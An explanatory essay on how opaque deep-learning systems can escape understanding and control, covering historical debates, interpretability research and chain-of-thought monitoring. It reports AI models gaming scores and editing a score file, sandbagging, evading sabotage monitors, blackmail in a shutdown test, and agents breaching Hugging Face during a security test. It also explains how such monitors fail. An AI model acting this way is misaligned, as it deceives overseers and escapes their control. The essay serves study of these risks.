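# Opaque AI and the abuse of power: how deep-learning systems can escape understanding and control, and whom that serves

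## What the concern says and where it comes from

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written instructions. Chatbots, face recognition and much credit scoring use it, as do software agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The resulting programs, called neural networks, can contain billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what a large network will do by reading its numbers.

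That fact raises two worries. The first is that a system may do something its owners never intended, and they may notice too late or be unable to stop it. The second is that the owners may be content with what the system does, while everyone else cannot find out what that is. Writers have argued about both since the mid-twentieth century, long before anyone could build such machines.

### How a network learns

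A bank might decide on loans using a rule written by an employee: lend if the applicant's income is at least three times the yearly repayments and the applicant has missed no payment in two years. A refused applicant can ask which condition she failed, and a judge can ask why the bank chose three times and not two. If someone at the bank adds a clause that excludes one district of the city, the clause is there in writing.

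Now suppose the bank uses a neural network. Its engineers collect the records of 100,000 past loans, each with a row of numbers about the borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid. The network passes a row through many layers of simple arithmetic and produces a number between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the probability of repayment. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights. These start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs more accurate.

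Say the network gives 0.30 for a borrower who did repay. The right answer was 1, and one common measure of error, the squared difference, comes to (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. The training program works out, for every weight, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. Then it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

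If the slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.01, a weight falls by 0.002. The network might now give 0.31 for the same borrower. The program repeats this over all the records many times, until the predictions stop improving. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn from text in much the same way. Their error measures how badly the network predicted the next word fragment.

The bank ends up with a file of numbers that may well predict repayment better than the old rule did. But even if the network in effect applies a condition about districts, nobody wrote that condition or can point to it in the file.

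People still chose the records and what counts as an error. LaCroix and Prince (2023), in *Deep Learning and Ethics*, describe the measure of error as a proxy for what the designers want, and any gap between the two leaves a loophole. For example, a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces may draw many games that its makers wanted it to win. They add that a network can also go wrong when the measure is sound, for instance because the training examples were unrepresentative. The bank's measure covers only repayment. A network may score well on it by means that the bank would reject if it knew of them, or by means that would suit the bank but that a court would forbid.

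### Four terms and a chain

The operator is the company, agency or person that runs an AI system and is answerable for it; in the example, the operator is the bank. A system is opaque to someone with a stake in its output when that person cannot find out how the system produced it. The philosopher Vincent Müller stresses that opacity depends on who is asking. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) observes that someone who is declined a credit card, refused bail or passed over for a donor organ will often have no way to learn how the system reached that output. With machine learning, he adds, the expert usually cannot tell either.

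Abuse of power means using economic or political power in ways that evade the checks on it. A bank uses its power when it turns down risky borrowers, but it abuses that power if it illegally turns down a whole district and relies on nobody being able to show it.

Loss of control is the most troublesome term because its definitions differ. In the sense that best fits this subject, it means that an AI system acts against its operator's intentions and the operator cannot reliably stop or correct it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the nearest thing to an official definition. The governments that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in England requested this review of the evidence, and over 100 experts contributed to it. Its stricter definition requires that systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control be extremely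 costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same wording. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, focuses on the operator instead. Its definition, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes, requires that the system stray so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to an earlier safe state.

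The difference matters when a model secretly works for somebody other than its operator, such as a foreign intelligence service or the head of the firm that built it. The operator does not control such a model, but the "anyone" wording does not count this as a loss of control because somebody else does. The operator-centred sense counts it.

That sense of "loss of control" is broad. *Signals in the Noise* concedes that a chatbot getting round one of its own safeguards is technically a loss-of-control event, and treats loss of control as a matter of degree. The Institute for Security and Technology grades its warnings from 0 to 5. A reader can therefore learn very little from the phrase alone about how bad an event was.

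*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system evades or opposes human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors do so or because they have come to trust the results. A ministry or company can lose control passively without any malfunction, by becoming unable to do without the system.

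The concern rests on a series of claims, each of which could be wrong. Training produces systems whose workings even their builders cannot understand. The builders therefore cannot rule out unintended action or a secret loyalty, meaning a concealed disposition, trained into the model by somebody, to advance one party's interests. Firms and public bodies nevertheless use such systems to help decide benefits, bail, prices, rankings and what voters read, and the people affected cannot contest grounds they cannot see. In the most extreme case, a small group might use AI in place of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and so take or keep power that others can no longer check. Audits, disclosure rules and courts are supposed to prevent such abuses, but they all depend on somebody being able to find out what a system does and whose interests it serves.

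Opacity accounts for less of this concern than people sometimes suppose. A bank can do plenty of harm with a hand-written rule that it keeps secret. LaCroix and Prince give the example of face recognition, which authoritarian states can use to identify and silence protesters. The system does exactly what its operator wants, and the protesters may know what it is for. Some networks that nobody can interpret, such as one that sorts parcels, pose little threat to anyone. But opacity does remove evidence of abuse. An official who favours his friends by ordinary means usually leaves an instruction, a memo or a witness. If he can get the same result through his choice of training data, he may leave a file of weights that no investigator can interpret, and he may be able to claim credibly that the computer decided.

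### Wiener and the governing machine

The worry about people abusing power came first. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked during the Second World War on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. He then founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Some people hoped that the new field's insight into society would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. In 1947 Wiener called this "a very slight hope", a remark that the historian Steve Heims quotes in his introduction to a reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950).

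On 28 December 1948, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics*, published that year, in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner" (towards the governing machine). The philosopher Mathieu Triclot, who studies the episode in *La machine à gouverner* (2010), calls it a dystopia at the birth of computing. Dubarle's review, which the activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), starts with modest machines, one to run a postal-cheque office and one to play decent chess. Dubarle then asks whether a machine might collect information on production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out what a population will probably do next.

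Dubarle based his argument on game theory. If government is like a game, a state with such a machine is always the best-informed player. It can make any other player choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation according to the plan, without outside violence. Dubarle did not think this was close. He argued that human affairs resemble games whose rules are incomplete and keep changing, partly because players react to what has just happened, and he pointed to the failure of the Gallup poll in the American election a few weeks earlier. He thought the predictions could become stable only if the mass of players was either unaware enough for informed players to exploit or willing to leave its decisions to a privileged few.

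The first of those conditions amounts to opacity. People who know how a machine predicts their behavior can act differently and make the prediction fail. A ruler who uses a machine to govern therefore has a reason to keep its workings secret, however easy or hard they are to understand.

Wiener quoted Dubarle at length and answered him. In the revised edition of 1954 he writes that the danger of governing machines is that a person or a bloc of people may use them "to increase their control over the rest of the human race". He thought the machines far too crude to seize control by themselves. He also said that political leaders could get a similar effect with no machine at all, through techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if someone had conceived them mechanically. He counted bureaus, armies and corporations as machines when they used people as cogs. Both points are a difficulty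 for anyone who thinks the problem began with computers.

The other half of the concern appears in the same chapter, in a discussion of chess. Wiener distinguishes a learning machine's preferences from the constraints its designers have fixed. If the designers leave the rules of chess out of the constraints and let the machine learn, he says, it may turn "without notice" into a machine that does an entirely different task. He warns that a learning machine is in no way obliged to decide as people would have, and that those who pass their responsibility to it will find that responsibility coming back to them.

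Six years later he made this point central. By then, programs that learned draughts could beat the people who had programmed them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) concluded that the makers of such programs do not have completely effective control of them, and his reasoning holds up well. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a machine works faster than its operator thinks, so the operator may understand it too late to prevent damage, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. With this kind of programming, the designer and operator also lose an effective grasp of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. On this account, opacity is a matter of timing as much as of principle, because an explanation that takes six months is little help in controlling a system that acts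 in seconds.

Wiener's machines were very simple by present standards, and his case rests on analogies to the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the bottle, and a bottle factory that maximises output until its owner goes bankrupt. These analogies are not evidence about modern networks, but they do show that the concern does not depend on any particular technology. That generality is a strength if the reasoning is sound, though anyone who thinks the same argument would have fitted any machine has reason to be suspicious of it.

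The political version persisted in France. In 1980 Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the country's school for senior civil servants, took up the phrase "machines à gouverner" in a *Le Monde* article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. He reported that the average French person already appeared in two hundred computer files. He thought talk of intelligent machines was a distraction, because people always conceive and ask the questions that the computer answers. He feared instead that officials would hide behind the machine's lack of responsibility.

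### After deep learning

The revival of neural networks in the 2010s brought the argument back, and more famous people now made it. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek responded to a Hollywood film with *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the British newspaper The Independent. They argued that the effect of AI depends at first on who controls it, and in the long run on "whether it can be controlled at all". They imagined machines that would outsmart financial markets and out-manipulate human leaders, and argued that no physical law rules out such machines.

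The weak point of this memorable formula is its neat sequence. The article gives no reason why the question of who controls AI should matter less as the question of whether anyone can control it becomes pressing. A firm or government that controls the most capable systems also decides how much risk to take with them, and everyone else bears the consequences.

Henry Kissinger, a former American secretary of state who admitted he had no technical background, became interested in AI through AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger (2018) feared that AI might misread its instructions, change human values, or reach the goals people set for it and yet "be unable to explain the rationale for its conclusions". The third fear is his distinctive contribution, because it applies even if the system makes no errors and nobody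 has bad intentions. If a system made better decisions than any official, a society that followed it would get good outcomes without knowing the reasons for the decisions. Müller draws the political consequence more sharply than Kissinger did, arguing that relying on a supposedly superior system that cannot explain its decisions is a fundamental problem for democratic decision-making.

Kissinger's essay contradicts itself about whether AI sets its own goals. He claims that AI, unlike earlier automation, "establishes its own objectives", but a few paragraphs later he says that AI playing Go has only one purpose, to win. The second statement is accurate. AlphaGo's makers gave it the goal, and it found moves that no human had thought of. The worry about explanation still holds, because a person can set a system's goal and have no idea why it recommends a given step towards that goal.

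Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for research that underlies deep learning. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) warned of "rogue AIs", which he defined as dangerous and powerful systems that would carry out harmful goals whether or not any human intended the outcome. The definition deliberately covers both systems that escape human control and systems that obey a tyrant. Bengio also asked who develops AI, for whom and for what purposes, and pointed to the commercial interests involved, including a possible payoff that he put in the quadrillions of dollars. He proposed a multilateral network of laboratories in several countries to research safe and defensive AI.

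Using one name for both cases makes sense to a potential victim, who may not care whether anyone meant the harm. It is less helpful to an engineer, because a method that makes a system obey its operator more reliably would help control a runaway system but would not stop a tyrant from misusing an obedient one. Bengio acknowledged that his field was divided. LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, had publicly rejected two statements that Bengio signed in 2023. One called for a pause in the development of more powerful systems, and the other called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio took the disagreement as a sign of great uncertainty, which he saw as a reason for more research.

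By 2026 these systems were acting for their operators as well as advising them. The international report that Bengio chairs warned in February that autonomous agents make it harder for people to step in before something fails, as Computer Weekly reported. It also judged that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control in the strict sense, and that there was too little evidence to say when they might. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) singled out Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an example of a system so capable at cyber attack that researchers should monitor it continuously, in case it could power agents that attack without human direction. It added that people might also cause a loss of control deliberately by releasing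 highly autonomous systems.

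## Why trained networks are hard to understand, and how much can be read today

*How the Machine 'Thinks'*, a 2016 article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Suppose a bank turns down a borrower. The bank may refuse to tell her why. It may publish everything about its system, but she may be unable to read code. Or the bank's own engineers may not know why the system rejected her. The distinction is useful because each source prevents different people from understanding the decision and calls for a different remedy.

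### Who cannot see in, and why

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025) explains that developers let only people inside the organisation see the training data, the training method or the measure of error. Customers, courts and rivals therefore cannot inspect them. Secrecy protects companies' inventions, but it also allows deliberate deception, a risk noted in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018). Firms also argue that access to a model's weights would let people get round its safeguards, as Tran describes in *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). That argument is sometimes correct, but a firm with something to hide can use it too.

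A different group, including the borrower and probably her lawyer and the judge, would lack the expertise to understand the bank's code even if they had it. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends better education in computing, and independent experts to advise the people affected. Both would work well for a hand-written program, but even an expert may be unable to understand a trained network.

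Burrell traces this last problem to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Training keeps whatever arithmetic lowers the error, whether or not it matches any idea a person has. Even the builders, who are hiding nothing, understand the result no better than anyone else. According to *The Tyranny of Data?*, the usual remedy is to choose a simpler kind of model that people can interpret, though it may be less accurate.

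A large network would be hard to understand even if every part made sense. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and a person reading one weight a second, day and night, would need over 3,000 years to read 100 billion. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) call this opacity in practice. A person may be able to understand the system but never finish the work, not least because its makers may retrain it within weeks. They distinguish this from opacity in principle, where no human can understand the system at all, and argue that virtually every system trained on a large dataset is opaque in both ways.

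A remedy for one source of opacity can leave the others in place. A law that forces the bank to publish its weights achieves little if nobody can interpret them, and an interpretation method that only the bank can use does not help the borrower. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's reasoning to AI regulation and adds several forms of opacity, including one that arises when a company regulates itself and nobody is independent enough to check it.

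*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three levels of opacity. Opacity is shallow when the person affected does not know how the system reached its output but the institution could find out, as when a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided". It is standard, or black-box, when the institution's analysts do not know either, and deep when they could not know, whatever effort they made.

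Müller's examples of the deepest kind of opacity concern data more than networks. No analyst can guarantee that a set of anonymous records will stay anonymous, because someone may later combine it with another dataset or invent a better method of analysis. A trained network poses a similar problem, because an engineer can test it on a million inputs and still not know what it will do with the next one. Whether analysts do not know or cannot know matters little to a borrower seeking reasons, and it is simplest to call both deep opacity. The difference matters a great deal to researchers, because they can hope to remedy opacity only where the analysts do not yet know.

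He also separates causes from reasons. Someone who asks why the bank refused her wants a justification, not just an account of what caused the output. Suppose engineers showed that living in a certain district had lowered her score by 0.1. They would have found a cause, and the bank would still have to justify lowering her score for it, but a court could at least start from there.

### Why single units mislead

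The obvious way to find such a cause is to look inside the network for the part that deals with districts. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every input, and researchers call each position in that list a unit. If one unit's value rose when and only when an applicant lived in the northern district, an auditor could simply watch that unit.

Researchers have good reason to doubt that each feature a network represents has its own unit. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many units. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses this hypothesis to interpret its experiments.

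A toy example with two units and three features shows the effect. The two units are the axes of a graph, and each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. Missed payments are (1, 0), the northern district is (−0.5, 0.87) and self-employment is (−0.5, −0.87). The overlap between two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, here cos 120° = −0.5. When an applicant has several features, the network adds their arrows.

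| Applicant's features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments only | 1 | 0 |
| Northern district only | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Self-employed only | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Northern district and self-employed | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features. Unit 2 rises for the district and falls for self-employment, so it stays at 0 for a self-employed applicant from the district. Because neither unit stands for a single feature, an auditor who searched for a unit that represents only the district would not find one. The bank could truthfully tell her that none exists, even though both units respond to the district.

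If she knew the arrows, she could do better. She could test for the district by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in the district arrow and adding the results. For an applicant with only that feature, the sum is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1. Using either of the other arrows gives −0.5, which she can ignore as a by-product of the overlap. But if the applicant is also self-employed, the sum for the district is only 0.5. An applicant with all three features leaves both units at 0, just as an applicant with none does. Packing features together this way works well only if few of them occur at once.

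In a real network, nobody knows the arrows beforehand. Much of interpretability, the research effort to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity, is a search for them.

### Finding the directions

Some explanation tools do not search inside the network. One kind takes a single case and estimates how much each input contributed to the output. Another builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Tran objects that the imitation leaves out much of what made the original complicated, and that different tools can credit different inputs for the same output. Tran also cites image classifiers that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Because people discovered the role of the snow, the example also shows that this kind of error can be found.

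Researchers use a probe to look inside the network for one concept chosen in advance. They run thousands of applications through the network, record the activity of its units, and fit a simple formula that predicts from this activity whether an applicant lives in the district. The formula can then score any new case for that concept. Probes take little computation, but they detect only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues add that a probe may recover information that the model encodes but does not use. To find out whether the bank's network uses the district, researchers have to change the activity along the direction that represents the district and see whether the loan score changes.

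Feature dictionaries remove the need to guess. A program takes a large collection of unlabelled activity records and searches for a long list of directions such that each record is the sum of only a few. In the toy case it should recover the three arrows. The directions have no names, so a person or another AI model has to describe each feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly. The description may be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "northern district" might actually respond to rented flats. Training a dictionary is also expensive.

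In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used dictionary features to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. For a single prompt, their method produces a diagram, called an attribution graph, that shows which features raised or lowered which others and so affected the output. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, illustrates what a traced computation looks like in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model combines the two names when it reaches "Jordan" and looks up what it has stored about him, including basketball and Chicago, before the sentence has mentioned sport. At the end of the sentence, the model retrieves basketball from what it looked up earlier.

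In the same commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache recall another of the Anthropic group's findings. When a model added two numbers and then described its method, the description had little to do with how it had reached the result. Tracing the network was a better way to learn how the model added than reading its explanation.

Tracing also has limits. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so a graph that explains one refused loan may not explain the next. The graph also approximates the network's behavior on that prompt with linear relationships, and it leaves out anything missing from the dictionary.

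### Words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues, whose work Anthropic published in July 2026, started from a different question: which internal patterns dispose a model to use a particular word, now or later? Their tool, the Jacobian lens, relies on the same kind of slope as training does, but it measures how the final layer would change if the activity at an earlier layer changed slightly. The researchers averaged these slopes over 1,000 prompts, to separate a general disposition to say a word from its use in one sentence. For each layer they get a single table of numbers, J. Leaving out a rescaling step, a reading then takes two multiplications:

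word scores = W × (J × activity)

W is the table that the model already uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. The researcher applies W to the model's activity at one point in the text and gets a ranked list of words.

That list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the readings partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In another test they swapped France for China, and the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that later layers use the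 pattern.

The readable part of the activity is small. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's internal patterns for various concepts into the part that lies in the directions the lens picks out and the rest. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Yet when they swapped one concept for another using only that part, the new word was among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the much larger remainder.

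The researchers also suppressed the readable part at every point in the text. The model still wrote fluently and could pull facts out of passages about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in multiple steps. Routine skills seem to run elsewhere in the network. When the researchers replaced Spanish with French in the readable part, the model identified a Spanish passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish when asked.

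Some of the readings help in judging whether to trust a model. In one staged test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. During an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file to make its results look better, and "manipulation" appeared in the readings as it typed the false values. The researchers found similar signs in models that colleagues had trained to have hidden aims.

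A model's ordinary output may not show a conflict that appears in readings of its internal state. The researchers began some of Sonnet 4.5's answers with a choice that contradicted its earlier preference. The word "BUT" then ranked high in the readings, but in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the imposed choice.

Training can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write about honesty and other principles if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They tested it, without any interruption, on progress reports about software bugs that an AI agent had invented. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. New words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared in the readings, and suppressing 176 such patterns raised the score to 0.22. This is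 good evidence that the model uses what the lens reads. It also suggests that a developer could train a model to produce more reassuring readings, whether or not its conduct improved.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The lens can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in outside text, comes out as two separate words. The list doesn't show how words are connected, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A harmful habit that training had made routine might not appear at all, just as the model's fluent Spanish did not depend on the part the lens can read. The researchers do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough to catch a sophisticated plan.

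Anthropic studied its own models and invited the commentators, so outside replication matters. Nanda reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are freely available. He expects the lens to give auditors useful hypotheses along with many false alarms. He does not expect it to flag everything important, and writes that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar".

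### What the chain of thought leaves out

A much easier method is to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. An overseer or a second AI model checks this text for signs of a bad plan. The text is in ordinary language, and reading it doesn't require access to the weights.

This should work at least sometimes. As Gurnee and colleagues explain, a standard language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing the next word fragment. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on a hard enough problem some of the reasoning must pass through the text.

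But a model need not write out all of its reasoning, and what it writes may be inaccurate. The arithmetic result shows that a model can misdescribe its own method even when nothing is at stake. If a harmful step is easy enough, the model may be able to take it without any written working. In mid-2025 the OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues helped write a paper that described reading the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, the technology site Gizmodo later reported.

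On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It also sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The news site The Stack reported that the model card described "a substantial decrease" in monitorability across most output lengths.

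OpenAI qualified these findings. They came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It had seen no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger might be confined mainly to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This last result is encouraging but hard to interpret alongside the others. If the system that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because it left fewer clues there, as well as because it behaved better.

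The next models may be even harder to read. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run a network's activity through the same layers more than once before producing a word, so the network can do more computation without producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they were alarmed because they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Their alarm did not necessarily mean that the loops had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead efforts to create an industry standard. A standard would address the right problem, because a company that keeps its models readable while its rivals do not may fall behind them in performance.

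### Whether understanding is catching up with capability

Optimists can point to how fast recent work has moved and how little computation it needs. Once researchers have computed the Jacobian lens for a model, a reading takes little more than two multiplications per layer, and Nanda found that ten short prompts seem to be enough to build a usable lens. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the readable part an important step towards interpretability. The results also suggest that training leaves more order inside a network than its billions of weights would suggest, which Anthropic contrasts with "a chaotic jumble of numbers".

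Tran, by contrast, sees opacity as a lasting structural feature of these systems. Even someone with all the weights may be unable to explain a given output, and companies that compete on speed and performance have little reason to sacrifice either for explainability. Tran therefore takes drug regulation as a model. Regulators have approved drugs based on trials and later monitoring, without requiring a full account of how the drugs work.

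The recent experiments are evidence against Wood and Rebera's further claim that almost all such systems are opaque in principle. The spider experiment shows that researchers can sometimes identify a step in a trained network's reasoning and change the answer by changing that step. One reason Wood and Rebera give is that people may not yet know the relevant mathematics, but that is a limit of present research, not of principle. Another is that no human wrote the learned part of the program, but physiologists understand a good deal about the heart, which nobody designed either.

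Tran's point about incentives is harder to answer. OpenAI says that keeping chains of thought readable is a core goal of its research, yet it released a model whose chain of thought was less informative than its predecessor's. The company concluded that overseers need methods that go beyond reading the text. The Jacobian lens is one candidate, but researchers developed it on ordinary networks, and we don't yet know how well it would work on a looped one.

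Much of the disagreement arises because people want to understand networks for different purposes. An overseer trying to catch a model falsifying a file needs only one revealing reading, and researchers are getting better at finding those. But to certify that the bank's network never uses the district, she would have to know that her tools had missed nothing. None of the methods described here can give her that assurance, and she can infer little about how much remains undiscovered from the number of impressive discoveries so far.

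The lens works on a model's internal activity, so outsiders cannot use it unless the company publishes the weights or gives them access. OpenAI ran its own tests of Astra's monitorability and chose what to publish about them. If interpretability succeeds only inside such companies, deep opacity would become shallow opacity. The bank would be able to learn why it refused the borrower, but she would depend on the bank to tell her. She would still be better off in one respect, because the bank could no longer claim that nobody can know the reason.

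## How AI systems come to act outside their operators' control

Training raises a score that only stands in for what the operator wants, so the trained network may not reliably do it. This matters even to a bank that might otherwise not mind being unable to understand how its network rates loans. An agent that can take actions has many more ways to exploit the difference between the score and what the operator wants than a network that only rates loans.

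### Score and goal

Chatbots and software agents are usually trained partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grading program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Operators train on this score instead of their real goal because the goal is usually too vague or too expensive to measure over millions of attempts.

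Suppose a company trains an agent to repair faulty software. R is the share of customers' cases that the repaired program handles correctly, and R′ is the share of ten tests that it passes. The agent can look for the fault, or find the test file and write a program that just returns the ten expected answers.

| Behaviour | Score R′ | Goal R |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Copies the expected answers | 1.0 | 0.1 |

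Copying earns a higher score than the alternative on R′ but a much lower one on R. Suppose the agent copies in 1% of its attempts at first. Under a simplified training rule, the new frequency of each behaviour is proportional to its old frequency times its R′ score, so each round multiplies the odds of copying by 1.0 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The agent copies in just over half of its attempts after 21 rounds and in about 99% after 40. By then, an engineer who watched only the average R′ score would think the training was going very well, because it has risen from 0.80 to almost 1.00, while the average for the goal, R, has fallen from 0.79 to 0.11.

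AI systems sometimes learn to score well without doing what their designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Human graders don't solve the problem. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate.

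One remedy is to score copying 0 whenever a check catches it. If the check catches it half the time, copying averages 0.5, which is less than honest repair scores. But if there is a subtler way to copy that the check catches only one time in ten, that method averages 0.9, and training favours it over honest repair. Real methods have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising such behaviour can produce models whose outputs evade the monitoring. They also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback, which makes sense, because training can reinforce a trick only if the agent tries it.

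An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when the score used to train it is sound. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same score during training, so nothing in the training favoured the first goal over the second. Similarly, an agent rewarded for copying answers in one exercise may learn to look for hidden answers in general, and this tendency may do no visible harm until the agent meets a situation that nobody tested.

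### When misbehaviour becomes loss of control

An early version of one leading chatbot sometimes threatened its users with blackmail. Researchers would call it misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicted with what its developers or users intended, but nobody had lost control of it. Bengio and colleagues think a loss of control would require three conditions. The system must be able to undermine human control, for example by deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other computers. It must also tend to use those abilities. And people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to cause harm, so the same model poses a different risk as a customer-service chatbot than as an agent with a cloud-computing account.

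In their February 2026 report, they wrote that agents could not yet sustain long autonomous operation, and that the relevant abilities had appeared only in rudimentary form in laboratories, where the models usually failed in basic ways or testers caught them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its response plans on a distinction within the report's strict definition, between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. It does not assume that every case of the second kind ends in extinction, but it treats the outcome as lasting indefinitely.

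*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that if an AI system causes enough disruption, people can lose control without the system gaining it. For example, if an AI agent scrambles a hospital's records, the hospital loses control of them even though the agent doesn't control them either.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of what its models could do, and it ran them on isolated virtual computers. An internal research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the trouble, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took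 part.

Many of the tasks were apparently impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. On an impossible task, honest work scores 0, so any trick that might pass has a higher expected score.

The model's training had also rewarded cheating. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Such cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, as did unauthorised messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The company says only that this may have contributed to what happened in July, but the sequence is what one would expect from the simple example.

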